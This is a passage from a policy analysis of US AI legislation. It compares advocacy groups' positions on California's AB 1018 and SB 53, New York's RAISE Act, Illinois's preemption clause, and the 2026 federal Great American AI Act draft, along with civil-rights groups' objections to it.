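The table below adds a federal draft from June 2026, which would have combined national frontier rules with limits on state AI laws. A dash means the group isn't on the list for that bill or, in the last column, isn't among the critics discussed in this section.

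| Group | AB 1018 (discrimination) | SB 53 (frontier) | 2026 federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEIU | Sponsor | Support | Against |
| TechEquity | Sponsor | Support | Against |
| Economic Security California Action | Support | Sponsor | Against |
| Common Sense Media | Support | Support | Against |
| Tech Oversight Project | Support | Support | Against |
| California Federation of Labor Unions | Support | Support | — |
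| Oakland Privacy | Support | Support | — |
| Consumer Federation of America | Support | — | Against |
| EPIC | Support | — | — |
| Consumer Reports | Support | — | — |
| Center for AI and Digital Policy | — | Support | Against |
| AI Now Institute | — | — | Against |
| ACLU | — | — | Against |
| Leadership Conference | — | — | Against |

Fifty of AB 1018's supporters took no registered position on SB 53, including EPIC, Consumer Reports, the Greenlining Institute and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights of the San Francisco Bay Area. Some may have quietly disapproved of SB 53. But following a bill takes staff time, and a group that works on fair housing may have had little reason to spend it on a bill about risks such as biological weapons.

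None of the SB 53 supporters that work mainly on catastrophic risk, such as the Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research, is listed as a supporter of AB 1018, the discrimination bill. Of SB 53's three sponsors, only Economic Security California Action supported AB 1018. The same mundane explanation probably applies to the safety groups. Still, if either camp neglected the other's bill in 2025, the lists suggest it was the safety groups more than the fairness advocates.

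Labor and consumer groups also had reasons to like SB 53 that had little to do with catastrophes. It protects some whistleblowers and sets up a 14-member consortium to plan a public computing cluster, with three seats for labor organizations and three for groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. In *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, welcomed wider access to computing power as well as the new safety requirements. Support from these groups shows that they didn't think SB 53 harmed their cause, but not that they considered catastrophic risks more important than algorithmic discrimination.

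In New York, some supporters presented the frontier bill as broader than it was. More than 150 parents urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the RAISE Act in a letter that the Tech Oversight Project helped organize. They wrote about technology that had hurt their families and argued that companies were already building frontier AI into products that millions of minors use (The Tech Oversight Project, 2025). RAISE is mainly about mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, so it would rarely apply to a chatbot that harmed one child. The parents campaigned for the bill as if it covered such everyday harms, rather than complaining that its definition left them out.

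Few people put the carve-out charge to the sponsors of the frontier laws, so there are few direct replies. Senator Scott Wiener argued that SB 53 would turn companies' voluntary safety commitments into law, according to a press release from his office. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, said in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* that it put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Neither senator addressed Hanna's point about priorities in these statements.

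The sponsors' actions are better evidence. Wiener voted for AB 1018 in committee, Gounardes and Bores shared a platform with Gonzalez, and Economic Security California Action backed both frontier safety and algorithmic-discrimination bills. At least these sponsors did not give up on fighting discrimination to work on catastrophic risk.

### Can a frontier law block a rule against bias?

A frontier law would be a more damaging carve-out if it stopped other governments from regulating discrimination. None of the three laws bars a state from doing so, but they differ in how they treat cities.

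California's SB 53 overrides only local rules on catastrophic risk, so its narrow definition of risk protects local rules on discrimination. It wouldn't stop Oakland, for example, from requiring AI developers to test their models for racial bias. New York's law has no provision on local rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so it doesn't affect New York City's law on bias audits.

Illinois's law goes further and makes the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State". If Chicago passed the same ordinance as Oakland, a frontier developer would have a decent argument that the city was regulating frontier models and had no power to do so. An employer might try the same argument against a city rule on hiring software built on a frontier model, though a court could easily decide that such a rule regulates hiring.

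Davis Wright Tremaine describes the Illinois restriction even more broadly, as barring local governments from regulating AI. On that reading, it could bar even a local rule on ordinary résumé screeners. The law doesn't affect the state's own ban on discriminatory AI in employment, which is the more important protection. But Illinois is the only state where a frontier law might interfere with a rule against bias, and civil-rights groups don't seem to have objected.

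### A trade in Congress

Civil-rights groups had already seen a federal bill lose the parts they cared about most. In June 2024, House drafters removed civil-rights provisions from a privacy bill, and 56 groups protested, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Audit Removal From Bill Draft Sparks Civil Rights Worries* (2024). Their letter, led by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Lawyers' Committee and the Leadership Conference, asked the committee to delay its work on the bill until the provisions were restored. The bill did not cover frontier models, but its history gave later warnings about a trade some basis.

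The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026, called the Great American AI Act, came closest to such a trade. It would have banned state rules on AI development for three years and given developers of frontier models federal duties in place of state ones. But a state that wanted developers to test hiring software for bias might have got nothing in return for losing its power to require it.

More than 130 organizations asked Congress to reject the draft, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). Their letter, Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, makes the charge most fully and names all three state frontier laws. The groups called some of the draft's frontier proposals important, including federal rulemaking on audits and enforcement by state attorneys general. But they argued that Congress could pass those at any time and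 "should not have to buy them" with a ban on state regulation.

The letter criticized the frontier rules for being weak. The groups wrote that even with the proposed additions, the draft wouldn't make any company produce a safe model or keep a dangerous one off the market. They listed chemical and biological weapons among the harms of AI, along with bias in hiring and medical care, and didn't say that Congress should worry less about catastrophes.

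Supporters of the draft said that states could still regulate the use of AI systems, as distinct from their development. The groups' main argument was that almost any rule about a model's behavior can be recast as a rule about development, because the only way to stop a model from doing something dangerous is usually to train it differently.

Suppose a state bars lenders from using a program that turns down Black applicants without justification. The program's developer would have to retrain it to keep selling it there, and could sue, arguing that the state was regulating development. The state might well win, since its rule applies to lenders. But a lawsuit against a large technology company could take years, and the groups feared that an attorney general with a small budget would drop the case. This worry is fair for rules aimed at developers but weaker for laws like Illinois's employment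 law, which a state can enforce against an employer without involving the developer.

Other critics described the draft as a trade. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "trades away" child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference said that "leaving civil rights behind is unacceptable", in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America expected a "weak and convoluted" system that would let AI companies do as they pleased while often stopping states from protecting people, according to the *CFA Statement on the “Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026”* (2026).

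However, the draft didn't clearly favor the frontier laws. The ACLU listed AI safety laws alongside antidiscrimination rules among the state protections that the draft could block, but the Washington Examiner reported that the draft would leave Illinois's SB 315 in place. According to the groups' letter, the sponsors mostly presented the draft as a way to turn the three state frontier laws into federal law.

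Someone worried mainly about catastrophic risk might have thought a national frontier law urgent enough to accept losing some state rules for three years. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, described the draft as a "comprehensive frontier AI safety bill". It also argued that the government had recently had to use powers not designed for frontier models to improvise a response to an AI company, and that Congress should fix this as soon as possible.

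But many supporters of frontier rules opposed the draft. About a dozen of the groups behind SB 53 signed the letter against it, including Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors. So did the Alliance for Secure AI, whose chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told the Washington Examiner that states should continue to lead on AI protections. Montoya-Boyer made her remark at an event organized by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also campaigns for AI safety rules. Route Fifty reports that the group then released a letter in which more than 200 state lawmakers warned that the draft could override laws against developing AI that discriminates against workers or home buyers.

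By late July, Obernolte and Trahan had separated the frontier rules from the rest. They introduced them as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office. Trahan's later revision would not override stronger state laws. The 130 groups had asked for roughly this, although nothing shows that their letter caused it.

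In a July letter to a commission of House Democrats, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) called for mandatory bias testing, independent audits, a right to sue and no preemption of state laws. It also wanted Congress to make both developers and deployers liable for disparate impacts. It argued that requiring victims to prove intent would give companies a reason to stay ignorant of what their systems do. Color Of Change, the Lawyers' Committee, the AFL-CIO and Americans for Responsible Innovation also signed. The letter doesn't mention the state frontier laws.

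In August The Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology went further, writing in *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup* (2026), "Guardrails absent civil rights protections are not meaningful guardrails." The center was talking about a group of Senate technology bills, some of which protected the privacy of users under 18, and it welcomed the Senate's action on them as a start. Taken literally, though, its statement would also condemn SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The center also cited its own poll, in which 75% of people wanted companies that use AI for decisions about jobs, loans and housing to prove that their systems don't discriminate. None of the three frontier laws requires that proof, but neither does Colorado's replacement for its discrimination law.
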